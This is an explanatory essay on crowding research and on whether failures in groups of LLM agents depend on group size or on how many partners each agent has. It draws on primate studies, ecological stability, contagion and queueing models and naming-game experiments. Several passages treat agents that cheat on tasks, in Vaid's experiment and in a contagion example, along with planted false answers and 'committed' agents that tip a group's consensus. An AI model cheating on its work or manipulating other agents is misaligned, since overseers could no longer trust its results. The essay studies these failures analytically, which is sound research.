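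Few studies have tested any of these mechanisms properly. *Conceptual and analytic issues in crowding research*, a review of the methods, describes two common mistakes. Some researchers tested whether density did less harm to people who had more control. This can show that control changes the effect of density, but not that density does harm by taking control away. Others found that density increased something such as arousal, but did not check whether the arousal led to poor health. A complete test must show that density changes the proposed mechanism, that the mechanism predicts the harm, and that density has less effect of its own once researchers account for the mechanism.

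For the contact hypothesis, this means showing that larger groups bring more interactions per member, that those interactions predict breakdown, and that headcount adds little to the prediction once interactions are accounted for. None of the dormitory or prison studies showed all three, because none both counted encounters and measured the harm that followed.

### Crowded monkeys and apes

Primatologists could watch animals all day and record what they did to one another, so their studies come closer to measuring interaction. Early results seemed to confirm Calhoun. In the 1960s, researchers reported that monkeys in Indian cities were more aggressive than monkeys in forests, and others described zoo groups as violent. But many early studies changed more than density. Some experimenters increased density by adding unfamiliar monkeys, which mainly tested how the residents treated strangers.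 In another study, a group of macaques moved into a corral 73 times larger than its old quarters, and intense fighting and killing followed. Aggression rose similarly when the group returned to a small pen two and a half years later. Since aggression rose after both moves, the disruption of moving may have mattered more than the amount of space.

This work produced two models. The density-aggression model predicts more fighting as space shrinks. The coping model predicts that, over time, animals in close quarters will groom and appease each other more to prevent fights, as Judge and De Waal (1993) explain in *Conflict avoidance among rhesus monkeys*.

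De Waal and colleagues describe a test of the coping model on 122 rhesus monkeys, a species known for strict hierarchies and frequent fights. Some lived in cramped pens in Wisconsin, others in large corrals in Atlanta, and others on an island off South Carolina, where each monkey had about 2,000 times as much space as those in the densest groups. All the groups had been together for years. Males were no more aggressive in the crowded pens, and they groomed other monkeys more. Females fought more, both with relatives and with other families. They also groomed members of other families more and made more submissive gestures toward them.

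Crowding affected chimpanzees even less. Among more than 100 chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre in Atlanta, some groups had a tenth of the space of others, but aggression did not differ measurably between them. At Arnhem zoo in the Netherlands, a colony spent each winter in a building with a twentieth of the space of its summer island. Aggression rose slightly indoors, but grooming, kissing and submissive greetings also increased.

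The Arnhem chimpanzees had more friendly contact in winter, and the crowded rhesus males groomed more without fighting more. Their headcount had not changed, and much of the additional interaction seems to have prevented conflict. A simple count of interactions would not show this, so the contact hypothesis would have to distinguish interactions that cause conflict from those that settle it.

During short periods of crowding, many primates avoid one another. Van Wolkenten, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Coping with Acute Crowding by Cebus apella*, studied 38 capuchin monkeys in two established groups. After giving the animals 30 minutes to adjust, they confined each group to about half of its indoor space for half-hour sessions. The monkeys bit, fought intensely, played and groomed one another less often than when they had the whole indoor area. They groomed themselves more, which may have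 calmed them. De Waal and colleagues compare this sort of restraint to the way people stand still and avoid eye contact in a lift.

Animals that keep the peace can still be stressed, however. The Yerkes chimpanzees scratched themselves more and had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol when they lived in small enclosures within earshot of other groups. By these measures, those in small enclosures without noisy neighbours were no more stressed than chimpanzees in large, isolated compounds, so lack of space did not cause stress by itself. The comparison did not include chimpanzees with plenty of space and noisy neighbours, so it cannot show whether noise alone would have caused stress.

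Some studies do find that crowding makes primates more aggressive. De Waal and colleagues write that aggression rose in "only 11 of the 17 best-designed studies", but that is nearly two thirds of them. *Social network changes during space restriction in zoo chimpanzees*, a later study, lists baboons and pigtailed macaques among the species that fit the density-aggression model. *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that fights became more frequent and more intense when the apes were indoors with less room, and that bystanders became more likely to step in and stop them. Crowding often increases the potential for conflict, and the outcome depends partly on whether the group has ways of containing it.

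In *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, de Waal attributes the violence among Calhoun's rats to another cause, competition over concentrated food sources, which would include the busy hopper where the behavioural sink formed. If he is right, neither the number of rats nor the number of meetings would have mattered much without competition for the same place.

### How the popular story kept density and lost interaction

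By the time this evidence had accumulated, a simpler account of Calhoun's work was famous, which Ramsden and Adams sum up as the claim that density equals pathology. The zoologist Desmond Morris wrote in 1967 that laboratory experiments had "proved conclusively" that population growth would lead to uncontrollable aggression. The critic Lewis Mumford blamed the barbarity of big cities largely on physical congestion and cited the rats as partial confirmation. The journalist Tom Wolfe borrowed the behavioural sink to describe New Yorkers rushing about like penned animals. In these versions, lack of room causes the damage, and Calhoun's concern with how often animals had to deal with one another is missing.

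Density had practical advantages as an explanation because it was physical and easier to measure than unwanted contact. Ramsden notes that social and medical scientists liked the prospect of showing that such a variable had consequences governments would have to address.

Calhoun helped spread the story. He compared his stacked nest boxes to tower blocks and called some of his animals "juvenile delinquents" and "social dropouts". He also welcomed Wolfe's essay, because he thought social ideas take effect only once they enter common speech. But the attention went to the horrors, and few people other than architects took an interest in his later experiments with redesigned pens.

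Many of Calhoun's critics then attacked the popular version of his work. According to Ramsden and Adams, these critics relied on his public image rather than a careful reading of his technical papers. When surveys of human populations gave inconsistent results, sociologists dismissed the rat studies altogether. Some also worried that talk of crowding distracted from poverty and inequality.

Freedman's and Baum's different interpretations of Calhoun's rat experiments shaped their own research. Freedman treated the experiments as studies of physical density, found that density had little effect on students, and doubted that the rats had much relevance to people. Baum understood them as studies of how the design of a space controls social contact, which led him to compare corridors with suites. Ramsden links this difference to their aims. Freedman wanted to defend dense cities as an alternative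 to suburban sprawl, while Baum wanted to help architects design less stressful buildings.

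## How to separate headcount from interaction density

An experimenter working with AI agents can set both the size of a group and the number of partners each member has, which nobody could do with prisoners or students. The expected result depends on how groups fail, and three standard mathematical models represent failure differently. A model from ecology describes whether small disturbances grow, and the other two describe the spread of an infection and the overloading of a queue.

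The table applies them to two imaginary groups of agents, using illustrative settings rather than measurements of real agents.

| Model | 1,000 agents, 10 partners each | 30 agents, all dealing with one another |
|---|---|---|
| May's condition (stable below 1) | 0.63, stable | 1.1, unstable |
| Contagion (new cases from the first case) | 0.5, usually dies out | 1.45, can spread widely |
| Queue (demand as a share of capacity) | 833%, overloaded | 25%, works normally |

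### May's stability condition

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, restates the ecologist Robert May's 1972 challenge to the common belief that more complex ecosystems are more stable. The argument concerns a system of S parts, such as species. Without the others, each part would return to its normal level after a disturbance, at a rate that May set to 1. Any part affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The effects are random numbers, as likely to be positive as negative, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the interaction strength. A large system like this is almost certainly stable if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1.

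The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. A part with ten partners receives ten pushes, some up and some down, and their sum is typically about 3.2 (√10) times the size of one push. The system is stable when this combined push is weaker than each part's own tendency to return to normal.

The full argument uses the eigenvalues of the table of effects, which give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. *Random matrix theory* (Baron, 2026) plots the eigenvalues of a table with 1,000 rows and columns whose entries have a variance of 1/1,000. They fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. In general the radius is σ√S, or σ√(SC) when only a fraction C of the entries differ from zero. Each part's tendency to return to normal shifts the circle left by 1. Disturbances die away if the shifted circle lies entirely to the left of zero, which requires a radius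 below 1.

SC is roughly the number of partners per part, k, so the condition amounts to σ√k < 1, and headcount no longer appears separately. With σ = 0.2, the limit is 25 partners, whatever the size of the group. A thousand agents with ten partners each are stable, at 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, while 30 fully connected agents are unstable, at 0.2 × √30, or about 1.1. If interaction strength, σ, doubles to 0.4, the limit drops to about six partners and both groups are unstable.

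The arrangement of the links can also affect stability. May compared random systems of 12 species with systems divided into three separate blocks of four. The connectance was 15% in the undivided systems and 45% within each block, so SC was 1.8 in both cases. Almost none of the undivided systems were stable, compared with 35% of the divided ones.

May's assumptions, including a mean interaction strength of zero, are doubtful for language-model agents. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view. With the smallest model, an exchange raised a pair's average confidence by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushes in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. If the average push is 0.1, ten partners contribute a total of 1.0, which is enough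 to reach the limit even though σ√k is only 0.63. The number of partners still decides the outcome, but far fewer are needed to reach the limit.

May also assumed that one part's effect on another is unrelated to the effect in return. Allesina and Tang corrected this in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* by multiplying σ√(SC) by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two effects. Predators and prey have a negative ρ because prey increase the number of predators, while predators reduce the number of prey. ρ may also be negative when one agent fixes another's bugs, since more bugs lead to more fixes, which leave fewer bugs. With ρ = −0.3, the 30 fully connected agents would score 0.77 and be stable. Agents that copy one another would have a positive ρ and become unstable with fewer partners.

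*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of such criteria, includes a further correction for uneven numbers of partners, as in a team with one busy coordinator. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that some random systems become more stable as their size and interaction strength increase, so May's condition is not a general law even for random systems.

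The condition also treats σ as fixed while k changes, but an agent that receives many messages may pay less attention to each. Suppose a total influence of 2 is divided equally among an agent's partners. With four partners, σ is 0.5 and σ√k is 1.0. With 16 partners, σ is 0.125 and σ√k is 0.5, so adding partners has made the group more stable. It is also unclear whether agents return to normal by themselves, because a misleading message stays in an agent's history. May's condition gives a reason to expect that the number of partners matters, but using it to calculate a safe number would require first measuring how strongly agents affect one another.

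### Contagion with fixed and growing contacts

Contagion models suit failures that pass from one agent to another, such as a false claim or a way of cheating. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues, 2011) breaks each uninfected individual's risk of infection into three factors: how often it contacts others, the chance that a contact is infected, and the chance that an infected contact passes on the infection.

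Under frequency-dependent transmission, each individual has the same number of contacts regardless of population size. If U individuals are uninfected and I are infected in a population of N, new infections occur at the rate βUI/N, where β combines the contact rate with the chance of transmission. Under density-dependent transmission, contacts per individual increase in proportion to the population in a given area, and the rate is βUI. *Detecting Emerging Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Virus in Human Households* compares a household of two, one of them infectious, with a household of four, two of them infectious. Each uninfected member's infection rate is the same in both households under the frequency-dependent rule, but twice as high in the larger household under the density-dependent rule.

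Agents that each read messages from a fixed number of partners should follow the frequency-dependent rule. If they all read everything on a common message board, the density-dependent rule fits better. Suppose a cheating agent has a 5% chance of passing the habit to each partner. The first cheat in the group of 1,000 has ten partners and passes the habit to 0.5 of them on average, so the outbreak usually dies out. In the group of 30, the first cheat has 29 partners and passes the habit to 1.45 of them on average, so it can spread.

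Ferrari and colleagues simulated populations of 100 to 10,000 in which the average number of contacts either stayed at six, grew with the square root of the population, or grew in proportion to it. In a population of 10,000, these rules give 6, 60 and 600 contacts. With the 5% chance from the example above, one initial case would cause an average of 0.3, 3 or 30 more. Across whole populations, transmission followed the density-dependent rule only when contacts grew in proportion to population. This held whether contacts were spread evenly or a few individuals had most of them.

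In real diseases, the route of infection is a poor guide to which rule applies. Ferrari and colleagues report that measles spreads about equally well in cities of different sizes, even though it passes directly between people and so might be expected to spread more easily in larger cities. They suggest that the limited size of school classes may explain this. In one experiment, a sexually transmitted mite infected more ladybirds when they were crowded, because they mated with more partners, although sexual transmission might be expected not to depend on density. An experimenter studying agents would also have to measure how contacts change with headcount.

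Even when contacts stay fixed, headcount affects whether an outbreak starts. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat unprompted, the chance that at least one does is 3% among 30 agents and 63% among 1,000. The large, sparsely connected group is therefore more likely to contain a cheat, although a cheat is more likely to set off an outbreak in the small, fully connected one.

How agents divide their communication also affects how an error spreads between them. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) compare two ways of dividing it in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. If every agent sends each partner the same amount, the number of new cases each case causes rises in proportion to the number of partners. If every agent splits a fixed amount among its partners, each link weakens as partners are added. The number of new cases per case then stays the same, and neither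 headcount nor number of partners determines whether an error starts to multiply.

Niu and colleagues tested the effect of extra partners with six instances of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false answer in one agent and gave each agent two, four or five partners. On average, 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 partners accepted the answer directly, a third of those exposed in each case. The design largely guaranteed this result, because each agent saw one reliability score for its own source and another for its peer's report, and always believed the one with the higher score. The peer's report scored higher for two of the six agents. The test therefore confirms that more partners mean more exposure, but it does not measure how readily agents pick up errors in ordinary work. When each agent had four partners, the error already reached every agent whose scores allowed it to spread there, so a fifth partner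 did not spread it any further.

Contact can also improve accuracy. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its partners' answers, and each answer has a 65% chance of being right. An agent needs 16 partners to reach 90% accuracy, but errors begin to multiply at 25 partners, so the safe range is 16 to 24. If agents accept errors twice as readily, no number of partners achieves 90% accuracy while keeping errors from multiplying. The calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, which is often untrue of agents built on the same model.

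Contagion models usually assume that each contact has an independent chance of passing something on. Agents may instead ignore a single peer but follow a majority. They can also pick up a habit from a shared file, so removing a cheating agent might not stop the spread.

### A queue of fixed capacity

Suppose a server can run 600 tests a minute and each agent requests five a minute. The server can then support at most 120 agents. The group of 30 uses a quarter of the capacity, while the group of 1,000 requests more than eight times what the server can run. With 150 agents, demand exceeds capacity by 150 tests a minute, so after an hour 9,000 are waiting.

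Delays grow before demand reaches the limit. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and take varying times to process, and the average time from request to result is 1/(capacity − demand). With 100 agents, this is 1/(600 − 500) of a minute, or 0.6 seconds. Increasing headcount by 18%, to 118 agents, raises the average tenfold, to 6 seconds.

Headcount alone can therefore cause a failure among agents that never exchange a message, but only while each agent's request rate and the server capacity stay fixed. Thirty agents would also overload the server if each requested 25 tests a minute. If the operator adds servers in proportion to the number of agents, the load on each server stays the same and headcount has no effect.

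Competition for a server is a form of interaction, but the number of requests per agent would not predict this failure, because each agent makes five requests a minute whether the server is idle or overwhelmed. Measuring interaction by the number of other agents sharing the server does not give a separate explanation either, because that number is the headcount minus one.

The queue model assumes that agents send requests independently and at a steady average rate. Real agents may send more when they have to wait. One of the polling programs from Anthropic's job-queue experiment would send 1,800 requests a minute, three times what this server could handle. Agents that slow down when the server is busy would instead reduce its load.

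Timing can also cause trouble. If 100 copies of one model start together and each sends its five requests at once, the server needs 50 seconds to clear them, even though average demand is only 83% of capacity. This delay occurs partly because the agents behave alike.

### A crossed experiment

A fair test must include large groups whose members have few partners and small groups whose members have many. The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol.

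The experiment combines headcounts of 25, 100, 400 and 1,600 with 4, 12 and 24 partners per agent, which gives twelve conditions. Even agents in a group of 25 can have 24 partners each if they all deal with one another. The experimenter assigns partners at random and keeps them fixed during a run. In every round, each agent sends one message to each partner, so it sends and receives as many messages as it has partners. Each agent has its own programming task that it could finish alone, so failures above the rate for lone agents must come from being in a group.

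A limit on partners has to cover messages received as well as sent, because one broadcast can reach everyone. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) describes a system in which each agent receives at most k messages a round.

Every agent gets the same number of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. But reading 24 messages uses more tokens than reading four, so agents with more partners would have fewer left for their own work. The experimenter can prevent this by setting aside a separate token allowance for messages and giving agents with fewer partners unrelated text to make up the difference.

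Each agent runs its tests on a shared server, sending five requests a minute. One arm of the experiment has a single server with a capacity of 600 requests a minute, regardless of the number of agents. The other has one server for every 25 agents, each with a capacity of 150 requests a minute, which keeps demand at 83% of capacity in groups of every size.

| Suspected cause | More agents, same number of partners | More partners, same number of agents | Effect of adding servers as the group grows |
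|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | failure rate rises | no change | failure rate still rises with headcount |
| Interaction density | no change | failure rate rises | none |
| Load on the shared server | failure rate rises between 100 and 400 agents | no change | the rise disappears |
| Similarity between agents | no change | no change | none |

If failures rise with the number of partners in both arms, but with headcount only in the arm with a single server, then interaction density and server load both contribute. The experimenter should also log how many tests each agent requests, because messages from partners could prompt an agent to run more tests. Server load might then explain why failures rise with the number of partners.

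To test whether similarity causes the failure, the design should also include some groups without messages and some with mixed models. If identical agents fail because they share a flaw, they should make the same mistake without any contact, and mixing several models in a group should reduce the share of agents that make it. Groups without messages should receive the same instructions as the others, since a single line in the team instructions produced much of the first-round cheating in Vaid's experiment.

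Another pair of conditions would separate the number of partners from the number of messages. In the first, agents with 4, 12 or 24 partners would all send four messages a round, spread among their partners over time. In the second, agents with more partners would also send more messages. If failures rise with the number of partners only in the second condition, the frequency of interaction is the cause. If they rise in both, the variety of partners matters by itself.

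To test how cheating spreads, the experimenter should plant one cheating agent for every 25 agents. Otherwise a group of 1,600 would be more likely than a smaller group to contain a cheater from the start, and headcount could appear to cause the spread.

The measure of failure also has to account for group size. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least one fails in 22% of groups of 25 and in practically every group of 1,600. The proportion of agents that fail avoids this problem. The effects of headcount and number of partners should also be compared for equal proportional changes, such as a doubling of each. Headcount varies 64-fold in this design and the number of partners only sixfold, so headcount could account for more of the variation in failures even if doubling the number of partners did more harm than doubling the headcount.

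### Confounds in existing designs

The most common problem is that the number of partners rises with headcount. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), researchers doubled a group from 10 agents to 20. A measure of how efficiently agents turned requests into completed tasks fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. The paper suggests that agents struggled because they had more potential partners. That may be right, but headcount had also doubled, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the drop.

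Fixing the total budget creates a different problem, because each agent gets less as the team grows. With 100,000 tokens, four agents get 25,000 each and a hundred agents get 1,000 each. Kim and colleagues matched total computation across their designs, which makes the comparison fair in terms of computation. But they also suggest that splitting the budget left agents in teams with too few tokens for complicated tool use. A large team could fail for that reason even if neither headcount nor contact did any harm.

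The task may grow with the team. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so larger teams had larger problems to solve. The success rate of teams using the model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 34.4% with two agents to 6.4% with a hundred. But when a single agent received all the data for the easiest problems, its success rate also fell, from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with a hundred agents' worth. Much of the teams' decline could therefore come from the amount of data.

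### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run the full design. The closest, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), combined several headcounts with several contact networks. Its agents played the naming game, in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and score if they match. The agents were simulated using response probabilities taken from four language models, which allowed groups of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Some groups were fully connected, and in others each agent had exactly four partners.

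Every group eventually agreed on one word with most models and word pairs. The exceptions were two word pairs played by agents based on Llama 3.1. With "young" and "old", no fully connected group of 1,000 or more reached agreement, while every group with four fixed partners per agent did. Neither result changed when headcount increased a hundredfold. With "more" and "less", having four partners per agent helped only a tenth of the groups of 1,000 and none of the larger ones.

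Agreement in the sparse groups depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every interaction, still allowing each agent four at a time, no group agreed on "young" or "old". The sparse groups' success therefore doesn't show that having fewer partners is enough to prevent breakdown, and the crossed experiment should include some groups whose partners change from round to round.

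Sparse networks also slowed agreement. For agents based on the model QwQ, groups in which each agent had four partners took up to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully connected groups.

The naming game only partially tests the interaction-density hypothesis. Its conditions differed in how many different partners an agent had, but the average agent had two interactions per round in all of them. The agents also had no shared resource or token budget, and their only task was to match words.

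Dhayalkar held the rate of interaction constant in simulated groups of 10,000 agents by having each agent consult one randomly chosen neighbour per round, however many neighbours it had. The average number of neighbours explained none of the variation in the group's final opinion. The model's tendency to drift and the wording of the messages had much larger effects, and groups based on four of the eight models usually came to believe false claims. This supports the idea that similarity between agents causes bad collective decisions. But headcount did not vary, so the study cannot compare headcount with interaction density. All eight models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

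*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept headcount at seven agents and varied the number of partners each agent had from two to six.

Cost is one likely reason nobody has run the whole experiment with working agents. Agents in the same group influence one another, so a run with 1,600 of them counts as only one observation. Twenty runs of each combination in both server arms would take 255,000 agents, not counting the groups with mixed models or changing partners.

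## A naming game played by groups of different sizes

Simulation makes part of the crossed experiment practical. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents playing a simple naming game while each agent's rate of interaction stayed the same. The groups' choices still changed with size, which is the best evidence so far that headcount matters by itself.

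### The rules of the game

The naming game, which Passaro and colleagues also used, is a standard model of how a group comes to share a convention, such as a name for a new object. Agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek wider agreement.

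Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, mostly in groups of 24 that chose among ten letters. With three of the four models, the groups had settled on a single letter by round 15. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models whose first choices showed no significant preference. Groups of up to 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds, but the study did not examine how size affects which letter wins.

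In Flint and colleagues' version of the game, a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Each encounter involves two agents, so the average agent has two encounters per round whether the group has three members or 100,000. Its memory always covers about the last two and a half rounds. Adding agents therefore raises headcount without changing interaction density, meaning encounters per agent per round.

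Live models would have been too expensive for the largest groups, so the researchers simulated agents using lookup tables. In each encounter, two agents each choose one of two words, so there are four possible outcomes and 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. For each memory, the researchers recorded the probability that a model would choose each word next, and the simulated agents chose words with those probabilities. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ, with eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". Group sizes ranged from two to a million, according to a university press release by Quadir.

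### Larger groups become predictable

GPT-4o agents with empty memories have no preference between "White" and "African". In groups, "African" wins more often, and its advantage grows with group size. The table gives the results. It also shows how often an agent's last five encounters would all be with different partners, calculated from the rules.

| Agents | Encounters per agent per round | Possible partners | Chance that the last five partners were all different | Groups settling on "African" |
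|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 26% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 99 | 90% | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 999 | 99% | 100% |

Flint and colleagues found the same pattern with every model and word pair. As groups grew, one word won more often, until it won every time the group reached agreement. Two agents were enough for this when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the result in groups of up to about 10,000.

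A group can also settle on the word its members individually favour less. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of Llama agents favoured "gay" only when they had six or more members. The direction of a group's bias also depends on the model. Individual agents had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his" across all four models, but in groups of 24, QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his".

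Headcount has this effect only because the agents interact. Copies of a model can behave alike without any contact if they share a preference, but the GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African". Without interaction, they would have stayed about evenly split at any group size.

### Why chance decides only small groups

At the start of a game, agents have little or nothing to remember, so their choices are partly random. In a small group, luck can easily give one word a clear lead. Agents remember it from recent encounters and choose it again, and the whole group may be using it within a few rounds. In a large group, random choices mostly cancel out, leaving any consistent bias in how the model responds to a mixed history. Repeated encounters then amplify that bias.

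In a simplified example, each agent has a 52% chance of choosing the favoured word, and the group adopts whichever word gets more votes in a single ballot. The favoured word wins about 55% of the time with 11 agents, 66% with 101 and 90% with 1,001. With 10,001 agents it practically always wins. Adding agents makes the group's average more reliable without changing how each agent behaves or how often it meets others.

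Flint and colleagues describe an infinitely large group, in which chance plays no part, with a mean-field equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, such as five successful encounters with the word "African". P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Such a meeting happens with probability x_i x_j, so the double sum gives the rate at which agents enter state k. The term −x_k gives the rate at which agents leave it, because each encounter updates an agent's memory. Since every game starts with empty memories, the equation always gives the same result for a given model and word pair.

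The number of agents does not appear in the equation, so once a group is large enough for the equation to describe it well, adding more agents no longer changes which word wins. This differs from an overloaded queue, where every additional agent makes the delay worse.

The equation also shows which agreements can last. As in May's analysis of ecosystems, small disturbances die away if the leading eigenvalue is negative and grow if it is positive. The study's preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), lists a leading eigenvalue of 0.255 for Llama's agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for its agreement on "gay". A few dissenters would therefore pull a large group away from "straight", but not from "gay". For GPT-4o, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable. Large groups settle on "African" because they start with empty memories, but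 a group that already agreed on "White" could stay there.

### Possible partners grow with the group

Encounters per round stay fixed, but any agent may meet any other, so the number of possible partners rises with headcount. An agent in a group of three keeps meeting the same two partners, while one in a group of 1,000 rarely meets the same partner twice within its memory. The bias towards "African" and the chance that an agent's last five partners were all different both rise most between 10 and 100 agents, so these results alone cannot show whether headcount or the variety of partners is responsible for the bias.

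The QwQ result is more informative. Between 1,000 and 10,000 agents, the probability that an agent's memory holds five different partners rises only from 99.0% to 99.9%. Over much of that range, though, chance still affected whether "Black" or "White" won. Since the variety of partners in memory hardly changed, headcount is the more likely reason that the outcome became predictable.

Passaro and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they used the same lookup tables but gave some agents exactly four lasting partners. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most of the time in every kind of network and at every size. The number of partners therefore rarely changed which word usually won.

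One of the two exceptions shows both effects. When any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had only four partners, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000, 95% of groups of 10,000 and all groups of 100,000. Limiting the number of partners therefore changed the winner, but "he" also won more reliably in larger groups, even though the number of partners and the number of encounters per round were both fixed.

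The number of partners had a larger effect on speed. QwQ groups with four partners per agent took up to 12 times as long to agree as fully connected groups. With 16 partners, no word pair took more than 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference was at most 5%. So contact with more partners helped these groups agree, and most of the benefit came from the first few additional partners.

Passaro and colleagues also built networks in which some agents had far more partners than others. An agent's success in these networks depended mainly on how close the whole group was to agreement. Agents with 36 to 100 partners had about 12.6 times as many encounters per round as agents with four or five, but the less connected agents typically needed only about 1.5 times as many rounds to reach the same rate of matching. If success had depended on an agent's own experience, they should have needed about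 12.6 times as many.

Even so, the game is a poor test of whether frequent interaction does harm. Agents change only when they meet someone, so doubling the encounters per round would produce the same sequence of events in half as many rounds, and the same word would win. The agents also have no token budget to exhaust and no other task for frequent encounters to interrupt. Flint and colleagues therefore show that headcount can matter when the rate of interaction is fixed, but not that the rate is unimportant.

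Group outcomes can also differ when headcount and the number of partners stay the same. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran a version of the game with ten letters and 16 live agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave every agent three partners but arranged the connections in eight ways. More rival letters remained in use when the connections formed tight clusters or the agents had longer memories. In the less clustered groups, the share of encounters that ended in a match fell from 99.6% with a memory of two encounters to 85.2% with a memory of ten.

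### Whether a biased choice is a breakdown

In most of these games, the agents succeed in matching their partners and collecting points, and a large group that always chooses "African" scores as well as one that always chooses "White". Flint and colleagues call the result collective misalignment because a group's choice can depart from its members' preferences, but they caution that this is different from a conflict with human values. A hidden bias could do harm if the choice concerned, say, whom to hire, though this is a different kind of failure from abandoned work or a flooded server.

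Two word pairs come closer to breakdown, because large, fully connected Llama groups never agree on them. Small groups do, so a larger headcount produces this failure even though no agent interacts more often. For "less" and "more", the mean-field equation explains the failure, because agreement on either word is unstable. But for "old" and "young", a change in contact fixed the failure by giving each agent four lasting partners.

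Giving each agent fewer partners can also make a group easier to manipulate. Passaro and colleagues started groups of 10,000 in full agreement, added "committed" agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to make the rest switch half the time. Committed agents typically had to make up 28.8% of a Phi-4 group to overturn its favoured word when anyone could meet anyone, but only 12.8% when each agent had four partners. For GPT-4o the figures were 16.6% and 12.2%. Llama groups became harder to overturn with four partners, as the share needed rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. An operator who limited contact to prevent breakdown could therefore make some groups more vulnerable to committed agents.

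The position of the committed agents matters too. In the networks with the most uneven connections, the typical share needed was 35% when they had the fewest partners, 16% when they were placed at random and 3% when they had the most partners. This weakness would not show up in the average number of partners.

The lookup tables make it somewhat less certain that these results apply to real agents. The researchers compared the table for Phi-4, using a memory of three encounters, with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 possible histories. Only four differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Simulated groups also closely matched live groups for three combinations of model and word pair. But nobody ran the largest groups live, and a working agent has a much longer and more varied history than five pairs of words. In a further test, which was too expensive to run across the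 full range of sizes, agents gave each other short reasons for their choices, and larger groups still became more predictable.

### Agents that see everyone's choice

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that larger groups can also have more difficulty agreeing in an experiment with a different flow of information. Each agent begins with one of two meaningless labels. One randomly chosen agent at a time then sees a list of every other agent's current label and chooses again. The agents have no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The amount each agent has to read therefore grows with headcount, from 29 choices in a group of 30 to 999 in a group of 1,000.

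De Marzo and colleagues estimated the group size above which full agreement becomes practically unreachable at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one simulation, they started with 150 Llama agents and split any group whose members failed to agree. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to agree.

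The researchers summarise a model's behaviour with a number they call the majority force, β. Let m be the difference between the numbers of agents supporting the two labels, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1 to 1 and equals zero when the group is evenly split. An agent then chooses the first label with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

If β is zero, the agent in effect tosses a coin. The larger β is, the more reliably the agent follows the majority. If β is below 1, this tendency is too weak for a large group to form a lasting majority.

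Part of the size limit comes from requiring every agent to agree. When all other agents support one label, an agent still chooses the alternative with a probability of about e^(−2β). If β is 2, that is 1.8%, so a round of updates would produce an average of about 0.5 dissenters in a group of 30 and nine in a group of 500. The larger group would never be unanimous for long, although about 98% of its members would support the same label. To keep the expected number of dissenters below one, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold, which rises with headcount even if individual agents behave as before.

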